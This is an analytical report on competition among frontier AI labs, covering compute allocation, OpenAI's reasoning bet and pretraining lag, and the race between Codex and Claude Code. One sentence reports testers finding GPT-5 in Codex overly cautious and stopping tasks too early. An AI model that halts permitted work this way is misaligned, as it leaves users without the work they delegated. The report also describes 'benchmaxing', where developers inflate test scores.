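# Why AI developers in a competitive race may make wrong research bets or fall behind rivals

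## Research bets, release dates and what it means to fall behind

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta run similar labs inside much larger businesses. These companies sell similar products, often to the same customers, and each watches what the others release. Each also has to decide, months or years before the results come in, which research to pay for and when to release a model.

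When an AI company's decision about what to research or when to release turns out badly, people usually blame competition. They say the company copied a rival, rushed, or kept improving what was selling while someone else found something better. These explanations are sometimes right, but decisions also go wrong for other reasons. A company can also be ahead of its rivals on one measure and behind on another at the same time.

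### What a lab has to divide

The scarcest resource in a frontier lab is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Some goes to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Some goes to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. Labs also need compute for exploratory research on unproven methods with no product attached, and for products, because every answer a chatbot gives a customer uses chip time that a researcher could have had.

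Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's spending and hardware, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimates $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for running models, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Both sets of estimates rely on press reports of private accounts, so the second digit of each figure is unreliable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

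AI developers spend most of their research compute finding out what to do rather than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. A follower that can see what worked should need less of this exploratory work, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea. Z.ai's does not, since it is only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

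In an interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, for a research staff of about 500. In a later interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he described three research groups: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and a third for alignment and post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining. Each group makes perhaps three to five large bets at a time, for a total of about nine to fifteen among some 300 projects. Management gives those bets big blocks of compute and leaves the group leaders a flexible pool to use on whatever else they believe in.

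A research bet is a commitment of staff and computing power to one technical approach before anyone knows whether it will work. Scaling, by contrast, means improving models by using more compute and data with a known method. Scaling can also disappoint, but it has a track record, whereas funders have to judge a research bet from the argument for it, some small experiments, and the reputation of the people proposing it.

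Choosing a release date is a separate decision from choosing research bets, but both draw on the same compute. More training usually improves a model but delays its release. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI argues that training GPT-5 further would have taken more time and compute, and that OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of market pressure. This is an outsider's inference about OpenAI's motive, but a plausible one.

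### Wrong direction, wrong moment, careless work

Suppose a lab spends a year on a model and customers dislike it. At least three different mistakes could lie behind that.

A lab that falls behind may have chosen the wrong direction, so that even with better timing and engineers, its approach would have failed or achieved less than the same compute would have achieved elsewhere. Or it may have chosen the wrong moment, for example by starting on a sound idea after rivals had already built on it, or by releasing a model that needed another three months. Or the idea and the timing may both have been fine, but the lab did the work carelessly. Chen gives the example of "benchmaxing", as OpenAI's researchers call it, in which developers train a model heavily on problems that closely resemble a public test, raising its score without making it better at anything else. He recommends keeping the people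 who write the tests apart from the people who optimise the model.

A wrong research direction, bad timing and careless work all look the same from outside, because each produces a disappointing product. It usually takes later evidence to tell them apart. If a rival succeeds with the same approach, the direction was probably sound. If the same lab succeeds a year later, having changed little except the date, the timing was wrong. If it succeeds after replacing the data or the testing, careless work is the better explanation. The distinction matters for any argument about racing because competition would have to cause each failure in a different way. It could draw labs toward the same method, force a date on them, or shorten the checks before release (whether it also makes them less careful about safety is a further question). Evidence that competition has one of these effects is not evidence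 that it has the others.

### Behind on what measure?

A developer is behind when it trails another on some measure at some date, but people who call a lab a laggard often leave out the measure and the date. The lag is the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level.

Revenue gives a fairly clear example of a developer falling behind and then overtaking its rival. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $13 billion in August 2025. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of that year and more than tripled in the next quarter, so it must have passed $13 billion between January and March 2026, about half a year after OpenAI's August figure. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI was a little above $40 billion. Anthropic's quarterly sales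 also passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

Which company was ahead in the third quarter of 2026 depends on the measure. Anthropic led OpenAI on sales. Its revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus. OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September works out at $12.5 billion a quarter. But Mowshowitz also judges that the practical quality of Anthropic's models was in a weak period, because people disliked several of its Claude Opus releases, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic was also growing slightly more slowly, at 45% over the quarter against 50% for OpenAI, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

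Even the lead in sales depends on how each company records revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was about $70 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four to annualize it, was $67 billion. Anthropic was still growing, so its September rate was probably higher than that quarterly average, and the two companies were too close to rank with any confidence when measured the same way.

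Two months later, at the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was still about $50 billion, some 20% below its own target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

Users and unreleased models also make it harder to judge which lab is behind. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. But 800 million people used ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher quoted in the report, thought that asking who has the best model was "the wrong question", because OpenAI's advantage now lay in its users' habits. Chen said in the 2025 interview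 that OpenAI already had internal models at Gemini 3's level and would release them soon. Outsiders could not check this at the time, and as research chief he had an incentive to say it. Still, a benchmark table lists only models that companies have chosen to release, so it can misstate the gap between two labs by as long as one of them has been holding a model back.

The right measure depends on the decision being studied. For a research bet, the capability of the best internal model is the most relevant measure, but also the hardest to observe. For a release date, users and revenue matter more. Leads on any of these measures may also be short-lived. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* counted three changes of favourite between autumn 2025 and April 2026, if OpenAI's return with GPT-5.5 is included.

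### Bad decisions and bad luck

A research bet can be the right decision and still fail. Say a lab has $100 million of compute to commit, and a new training method has a 60% chance of working. The method is worth $300 million to the lab if it works and nothing if it fails, so the expected return is 0.6 × 300 = $180 million, or $80 million more than the cost. Spending the same compute on improving the existing model would return a guaranteed $130 million, which is only $30 million more than the cost. A lab that can survive the loss should therefore take the bet, despite the 40% chance of getting nothing back. If it makes three such bets, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784).

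One failed model is evidence of bad judgement, but fairly weak evidence. Suppose that half of all labs make bets like this one, with a 60% chance of success, and the other half make poor bets, with a 20% chance. One failure raises the chance that a given lab is a poor chooser from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. A single success is somewhat stronger evidence of good judgement. It raises the chance that the lab is a good chooser from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, which still leaves a 25% chance that the lab is a poor chooser that got lucky.

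The same example shows that reacting to a rival can be reasonable, and that similar news can justify opposite responses depending on which project it makes less valuable. If a competitor looks likely to succeed first, the prize for the risky method might shrink from $300 million to $150 million. The expected return would then fall to $90 million, below the cost, and the lab should drop the project even though its chance of technical success has not changed. But the competitor's progress might instead hurt the old product, so that polishing it returns $90 million instead of $130 million. That would strengthen the case for the risky method.

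Real labs have only rough estimates to work with. Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, Axios reported, while OpenAI missed its targets for revenue and users. If companies misjudge their own sales by that much, their estimates of whether an untried training method will work are presumably even less accurate.

### Three questions, and four other suspects

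A fair judgement of any of these decisions should consider what was known at the time, how rivals' moves influenced the decision, and what happened afterwards.

Research bets are hard to judge because most of the testimony comes from people whose bets succeeded. Chen, for example, called OpenAI's early work on reasoning a "very unpopular bet" after it had paid off. He says OpenAI also writes up its failed bets, but outsiders seldom get to read those accounts. Documents and statements from before the result was known are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

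The order of events can help show whether a rival influenced a company's decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT in December 2025, after Gemini 3 had come out, which makes Google's release a likely cause. Sometimes a company states the motive itself. Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's reading, told prospective investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI research that improves itself. Neither kind of evidence establishes what the company would have done without rivals, which is the comparison needed to judge their influence. Assessments of a decision's results can also change depending on when they are made.

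Four other causes can produce the same mistakes without a race, and each has to be ruled out before attributing them to competition.

Researchers may be short of chips for reasons other than the race, and company size is one. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their labs share it with cloud customers and with the systems that recommend videos and posts. Epoch AI's first guess is that the labs get about half. A researcher there may be refused chips because the advertising business needs them rather than because the company fears OpenAI.

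Past success can also lead a developer to make the wrong research bet. Chen recalls that when some people at OpenAI wanted to work on reasoning, colleagues asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" People in monopolies ask the same question. Internal politics distorts choices too, and Chen says that researchers try to strike backroom deals for chips. Because compute is scarce, everyone has to turn down some projects. With 300 projects on the list, some good ideas go unfunded regardless of what Google is doing.

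Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lab rejected a research bet because of competitive pressure or on scientific grounds. Tworek led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026, after seven years. He had wanted more staff and compute for models that keep learning from new data, and people close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership refused. One former employee blamed the race with Google and Anthropic for narrowing OpenAI's research in general. Another person familiar with the research said that anyone outside the central teams had to play politics. But people who knew of the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing kind of language model more promising. If that is right, the refusal may have been an ordinary research judgement, and possibly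 a correct one.

Chen rejected the wider charge, saying that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute. His claim and the complaints could both be true. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, but the rest included experiments to prepare the next language model. A lab could spend nearly all of that remainder on such experiments, count it as research, and still turn down everyone who wanted to try something else.

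## OpenAI's bet on reasoning models and its weaker pretraining

OpenAI began working on reasoning models before any competitor had one. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said its researchers started experimenting with giving a model more computing time to answer a question around 2020, just after training GPT-3. He said they began developing the idea of reasoning in earnest in 2021. Mark Chen dates the company's commitment somewhat later, saying in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, from December 2025, that OpenAI had made the bet "more than two years ago", so in 2023 at the latest.

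The bet was unpopular because pretraining and post-training were already working, and a third stage would take people and chips away from useful work. Chen credits Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the conviction to push on anyway. Even then, he says in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, it took "a lot of steering" to get the whole company behind the idea. McGrew remembers less of a struggle and says the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" by 2020. Both men are looking back on a success they contributed to. The idea may have been obvious to the senior researchers but not to most of their colleagues.

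### Why reasoning worked

A model that has only been through pretraining answers by something like intuition. McGrew compares it to asking a person to multiply two five-digit numbers on the spot. Almost nobody can do this instantly, though most people can with pencil and paper. Early language models, including GPT-3, had no equivalent way to work through a problem before answering.

Researchers outside OpenAI had already found that a model does better when told to think step by step, writing out a "chain of thought" before its answer. OpenAI wanted to train that ability directly. Imitating human text could not take it very far, because people publish their conclusions but leave out most of the thinking behind them. Reinforcement learning can work without many written examples of that thinking. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training strengthens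 the chains of thought that led to correct ones. The model can then find ways of reasoning that no human wrote down.

Reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check. Chen says it has done best in mathematics and computer science, where a solution is right or wrong, and has struggled in fields such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about the same piece. A lab still needs pretraining to give its models broad knowledge of other fields.

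OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. On several hard tests, o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o, the company's previous main model, whose scores ranged from near zero to about 60%. Interconnects' *Crafting a good reasoning model* reports a claim by Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, that the two models share a pretrained base and differ only in post-training. If Patel is right, nearly all of the improvement came from the new post-training method.

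The next model, o3, followed in April 2025. McGrew thinks the most interesting difference was that o3 could use tools, such as a program for running code, in the middle of its chain of thought. The team had wanted this while training o1 but found it difficult to build. The improvement took about half a year even though everyone involved expected it, and McGrew took this as a sign that many easy gains remained.

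The gains took so little compute partly because labs had been using little for post-training. McGrew says a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its pretraining compute, so each equal improvement requires multiplying that compute by the same factor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, and a tenfold increase in either improves the model by a similar amount. Increasing post-training tenfold would take 9 more units, while increasing pretraining tenfold would take 900 more.

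This advantage shrinks as post-training grows. A second tenfold increase in post-training takes 90 units and brings it level with pretraining. A third takes 900, as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. The assumption of similar gains is crude, since a model learns different things in the two stages. But the pattern fits McGrew's 2025 forecast that labs would use up the easy improvements in reasoning and progress would then slow.

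Reasoning was also quicker to improve. McGrew says a large pretraining run fills a whole data centre for months, and the next big step up usually has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years to build.

### What OpenAI got for going first

Rivals caught up quickly, releasing their own reasoning models three to five months after o1-preview. OpenAI had been developing the method for about three years, by McGrew's dates. Google released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic added reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

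Those months don't measure how long it takes to copy the method from nothing, because the other labs may have had their own projects under way. Some also had people who knew OpenAI's early thinking. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was among the researchers who discussed the roadmap in 2020, according to McGrew. Still, every lab learned from o1 that the approach worked at scale, and that knowledge is valuable. For example, the risky method in the previous section cost $100 million and had a 60% chance of being worth $300 million, for an expected profit of $80 million. A follower that has seen the method succeed can treat the chance as close to 100%. Even if arriving late cuts the method's value to $200 million, the follower makes about $100 million, which is more than the first lab's expected profit.

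Chen responds that being first at a new method is worth more than a short lead on benchmarks. He says a lab can always ship a small update that puts it ahead for "a couple weeks or a couple months", but the lab that finds the next method gets to shape how it develops and learns about all the research directions around it. His argument has some support, since OpenAI had o3 out within a few months of its rivals' first reasoning models. But OpenAI had the method to itself for only a few months, not much longer than the leads Chen dismisses. Any lasting advantage it gained must have come from what its researchers had learned, which outsiders have no good way to measure.

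McGrew is more pessimistic about the value of a better model on its own. He says business customers can switch between frontier models very easily, so selling models is a poor business once training costs are counted. He thinks a frontier model is mainly worth having because it gives a company the option to build whichever applications turn out to be valuable. On that view, o1 would pay off for OpenAI only if the company also built the products that reasoning made possible, and in coding Anthropic built them first.

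The bet at least kept OpenAI from being one of the followers. It also let the company keep improving its models while its pretraining was going badly.

### GPT-4.5 and the lost year

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretraining run. It was expensive to use, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers that summer.

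OpenAI may have done the pretraining well even though GPT-4.5 disappointed customers. If returns are logarithmic, even a well-run project with ten times the compute produces only one step of improvement, and customers in early 2025 were comparing that step with the leap from GPT-4o to o1. GPT-4.5 might have looked impressive a year earlier, so this could have been a case of the bad timing discussed in the previous section.

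OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI gives two reasons. Additional chips brought larger gains in post-training than in pretraining, and OpenAI could not yet scale post-training up to the size of the GPT-4.5 run. If it had tried to combine heavy post-training with a base model as large as GPT-4.5, it would have run short of time and of compute for the necessary experiments. These reasons make sense for a single model, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI did not release another fully retrained base model until GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about fourteen months after GPT-4.5.

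By the end of 2025, OpenAI's gap in pretraining had started to look like a weakness. The Information reported in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that Google's Gemini 3 owed much of its quality to better pretraining, an area in which OpenAI had "recently struggled". According to the article, many researchers believe that better pretraining is the key to getting a model to generalise, or handle subjects and problems that its training data did not cover. A lab that is good at reinforcement learning but weak at pretraining may therefore produce a model that excels at the kinds of problem it practised on but disappoints on others.

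Chen partly conceded the point in December 2025. He said OpenAI had spent the last half year "supercharging" its pretraining, and that he and Pachocki had been "building that muscle" and putting together a "superstar team". This implies that OpenAI's pretraining was weak in the first half of 2025 or earlier. He also said that because of this work, OpenAI could now "easily" match Gemini 3 on pretraining.

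Sam Altman was blunter the following August, when he told TIME that the company had made missteps and that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", as quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). He was comparing OpenAI with its own plans, not with Google. Executives preparing to sell shares to the public don't often volunteer such admissions, which makes this one more believable than Chen's confidence eight months earlier. But OpenAI was about a week from launching GPT-6 Astra, and it had some reason to admit having been behind because it could then present the launch as a comeback.

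### How the lab divides its compute

Chen and Pachocki rank OpenAI's roughly 300 projects every one to two months, a process that should have caught the problem. Chen says the ranking also shows staff what matters, because OpenAI allocates compute according to it. Projects outside the core priorities have to be "clearly number two", and he says the hardest part of the job is telling a team that the lab can't fund its work at the moment.

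He adds that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the model it releases, and that it doesn't try to replicate other labs' results or catch up with them on benchmarks. The first claim fits Denain and Wu's estimate, but little can be inferred from it about pretraining. Exploration includes experiments on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the total can stay high while one takes compute from the other.

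In his June 2026 interview, Chen said that the high-level roadmap should stay stable, while the order of the work and the "relative resourcing" of its parts can change. Pretraining may have slipped this way, keeping its place on the roadmap throughout 2024 and 2025 but losing chips and good people to reasoning, a little at each review. A project that can show results in six months also has an advantage when projects are ranked every month or two, especially over one that has to wait for a data centre. Chen has not described it happening this way, and he says he keeps the core roadmap in view when he ranks projects, which should offer some protection.

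### Where OpenAI's models stand now

The first product of the rebuilding was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI called "Spud" internally. It came out on 23 April 2026, a week after Anthropic's latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Shortly before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that it was a new pretrained base containing "maybe two years worth of research". GPT-5.5 topped leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles and overall intelligence but was poor at identifying gaps in its knowledge, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

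GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. When asked whether it came from a new pretraining run, he declined to discuss the details. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

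Independent testers saw a smaller change at first. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points on its general Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On coding tasks, however, Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using a third as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Someone who looked only at the general index might have missed this gain and taken Astra for another GPT-4.5, a huge training run that brought little improvement.

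The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better on the general index. In mid-November 2026 it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It scored higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). The index had changed since September, lowering GPT-6 Astra's score from 61 to about 57, so scores from the two dates are not comparable. OpenAI's models also offered the best performance for the money at most price levels.

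Two of the November results bear more directly on pretraining, where a model gains most of its knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 in the accuracy of its factual answers, and second again on a test that combines knowledge with reasoning. These results suggest that OpenAI has largely repaired its pretraining, although better post-training could account for some of the improvement. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still had a 59% hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the relevant knowledge. It was also no better than GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent.

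### A fair price, or neglect?

OpenAI's decision to move resources from pretraining to reasoning was reasonable given what it knew at the time. Reasoning offered cheaper gains and delivered them within months, while GPT-4.5 had just suggested that a bigger pretraining run would bring disappointing improvements. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic also adopted the method, which is good evidence that the direction was right. On this evidence alone, weaker pretraining would be an acceptable tradeoff.

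But Altman called it a misstep, and OpenAI would not have fallen behind its own plans if it had deliberately delayed pretraining. Google took up reasoning within months and improved its pretraining as well, which makes it harder to see OpenAI's weaker pretraining as a reasonable tradeoff. It also means that diminishing returns can't fully explain OpenAI's trouble. Chen says people have declared pretraining finished many times, and that better engineering, better data or a new idea has always overcome the obstacle. If he is right, Google found improvements in 2025 that OpenAI missed.

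It's harder to show that hurry was to blame. OpenAI chose reasoning when there was no rival reasoning model to respond to, and the colleagues who resisted the choice were defending pretraining. Competition could have hurt pretraining later, once other labs had reasoning models and OpenAI had to keep improving its own to stay ahead. Epoch AI also suspects that market pressure influenced when GPT-5 was released. These pressures would have kept the best people on the work that produced results fastest. Chen rejects this picture of the lab, and says the important thing is "to not get caught up in that competitive dynamic". Google's example doesn't settle the matter, since Google has far more computing power of its own. Even a lab in no hurry would have had to choose between reasoning and pretraining on OpenAI's budget.

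Brockman's account is evidence against the claim that OpenAI's leadership neglected pretraining. In April 2026 he said he had spent most of his effort over the past 18 months on the computing infrastructure for very large training runs, which means he started around October 2024, a month after o1-preview. Hardware problems may also have slowed pretraining. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that a difficult start with new Nvidia equipment had delayed very large models, but that it was working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes", which could be agreement with either point.

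OpenAI most likely kept paying for large computing clusters but let the team that knew how to use them become too weak. That would be a narrower failure than choosing the wrong method, and easier to avoid. A larger pretraining run in early 2025 would have taken chips away from work on reasoning models. Keeping a strong group of pretraining researchers, with enough compute for small experiments, would have cost far less, and OpenAI could probably have done it without delaying o1 or o3. By Chen's account, it began rebuilding that group only in mid-2025, several months after GPT-4.5 came out.

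## OpenAI's product priorities and its late start in coding agents

Reasoning models are especially useful for programming. A model can write code, run it, read the error message and try again within seconds, so more thinking time leads to better software. A system that does this with little supervision is called a coding agent. OpenAI had a head start because it had released the first reasoning model and built the model behind GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI programming tool. Yet developers adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and by early 2026 Anthropic was earning more than twice as much from it as OpenAI was from its own agent, Codex.

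### An early lead in coding

WIRED reported much of this history in 2026, drawing on more than 30 interviews. OpenAI first showed Codex in 2021, when the name referred to a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, used it in Copilot, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. OpenAI then reassigned the Codex team. When ChatGPT became popular, the company focused on the chatbot, left coding to Copilot, and invested in multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text.

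This was a reasonable choice in 2022. Models could finish a line of code but not carry out a whole task, and OpenAI's partner Microsoft was already selling the obvious product, a code-completion tool.

The choice was harder to defend by the middle of 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, beginning more than a year of what Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* calls "uncontested dominance" in coding. WIRED attributes part of Anthropic's success to training on the kind of messy code that real companies have. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models could win programming contests but had never seen a real company's codebase, and that OpenAI was "behind on" this kind of usability until it got serious about the problem in mid-2025.

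The contests suited the training method described in the previous section because every contest problem comes with a way to check the answer. Someone maintaining ten-year-old billing software, by contrast, has to deal with vague requests and other people's odd habits. Brockman also said that labs had become very good at training models on tasks they could measure. OpenAI's success with reasoning may therefore have led it to focus its coding work on the wrong kind of problem, while high contest scores made that work appear to be going well.

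OpenAI had good commercial reasons to pay attention to coding. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that ChatGPT had become a multibillion-dollar business in large part because programmers used it.

### Claude Code and the cloud version of Codex

OpenAI was already working on a competitor when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Coding had become a company-wide goal in late 2024, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every and interviewed six people involved in Codex. Several OpenAI teams were working on the problem separately and disagreed about whether an agent should run in a code editor, in the terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), or on its own computer in the cloud.

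Claude Code ran in the terminal, worked with the files and tools already on a programmer's computer, and let the programmer interrupt it at any point. Its creator, Boris Cherny, told Newton, of the newsletter Platformer, that it began as "a little prototype" and that within weeks the people sitting nearby, and then much of Anthropic, had started using it.

OpenAI had also tried a terminal prototype, but the team dropped it after a month and bet on the cloud. It built Codex Cloud in about seven weeks and released it on 16 May 2025. A user described a task in ChatGPT, and the agent worked on a separate machine and sent back finished changes for approval. OpenAI's staff liked it. Outside developers praised the idea but seldom used the product, because they had to spend hours recreating their own computer's setup in the cloud. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's engineers hadn't run into this problem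 because they all share a standard setup. Outside developers also couldn't correct the agent halfway through a task, and even a follow-up question started a new machine. Alexander Embiricos, then head of product for Codex, also thought the model wasn't yet smart enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken their own staff's enthusiasm as a sign that their products worked. This was better evidence for Anthropic, because Claude Code used whatever its engineers had on their machines, much as it would for a customer. Codex Cloud depended on something that OpenAI had and its customers lacked, which a trial with a few dozen outside companies would probably have revealed.

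Imitation probably doesn't explain the decision, because copying Claude Code would have meant building a tool for the terminal. Competition may have affected the schedule, though, and seven weeks left little time for outside trials. OpenAI did release a small terminal tool, Codex CLI, in April 2025. But it treated Codex as a research project and gave it far less money and publicity than ChatGPT, according to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), and the tool worked badly on Windows.

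### The Windsurf deal

OpenAI also tried to enter the market by buying Windsurf, a startup that made an AI code editor. In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay $3 billion for the company. The purchase would have given OpenAI Windsurf's engineers, technology and customers. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a big announcement for the next day, but none came.

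Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was one obstacle. According to Analytics India Magazine, it gave Microsoft rights to the intellectual property of any company OpenAI acquired, and OpenAI was unwilling to hand over Windsurf's. Microsoft sold Copilot, so OpenAI would have been paying $3 billion to strengthen a competitor's product along with its own. Windsurf's exclusive negotiating period with OpenAI ended in July, and Google then struck a licensing deal, Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Mohan and several colleagues, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, acquired the rest of the company.

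Losing Windsurf cost OpenAI about two months and some good engineers, who went to Google. The engineering manager of the Codex team left for Cursor, another coding startup, at around the same time. But the loss of Windsurf probably mattered less than it appeared to that summer. Windsurf made an editor for people who still wrote and read code themselves, and some programmers had already stopped working that way. Shipper's staff at Every were giving whole tasks to Claude Code and leaving it to work alone. When they tried GPT-5 in Codex before the model's August release, they found it quick and clever but too cautious, and it kept stopping too early.

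### How Codex recovered

OpenAI put Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer who had spent most of his career building tools for researchers, in charge of Codex. He moved the agent back onto the user's own computer and had its core rewritten so that the same agent could run in a terminal, an editor, a desktop app or the cloud. A team under Michelle Pokrass sat beside programmers, watched where the model went wrong, and turned those mistakes into training tasks. 机器之心 reports that use of the new editor extensions grew more than tenfold by October.

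Codex use rose from 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 to nearly 40% in January 2026, according to WIRED. Claude Code was also growing quickly, so Codex use must have grown well over eightfold in those four months. 虎嗅网's estimate for early 2026 is lower, at about 600,000 weekly users, less than a quarter of Claude Code's total. The two estimates probably use different measures, but Anthropic is well ahead in both. In mid-January, a writer at Every praised Codex for complex, detailed projects but still did most of their programming in Claude Code (*OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do*, 2026).

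By WIRED's figures, Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, and Codex just over $1 billion. Latent Space put Claude Code at about a tenth of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualized revenue in September 2025, or $500 million. If Claude Code's revenue grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would have passed $1 billion around mid-November, which puts Codex only two or three months behind.

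Anthropic used those months well. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Then its growth slowed. TickerTrends, a data firm, estimates that Claude Code grew 5.2% and Codex 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. At that rate, Claude Code would still nearly double in a year. 虎嗅网 attributes the slowdown to Anthropic having already won most of the developers who were easy to persuade.

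Codex's user numbers have since grown rapidly, but they have also become harder to interpret. OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, over six times as many as in February (OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026)). In July it folded the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. It then began announcing combined totals for the two products, which reached about 20 million in August and over 40 million by mid-October. These totals include programmers who left Claude Code as well as ChatGPT users who wanted help with a spreadsheet. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers grew by about 50% between the start of July and late August, compared with 35% for the company as a whole. But no public figures showed how many Codex users were becoming high-paying business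 customers.

Anthropic still took Codex's growth seriously. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing Codex's seven-millionth user.

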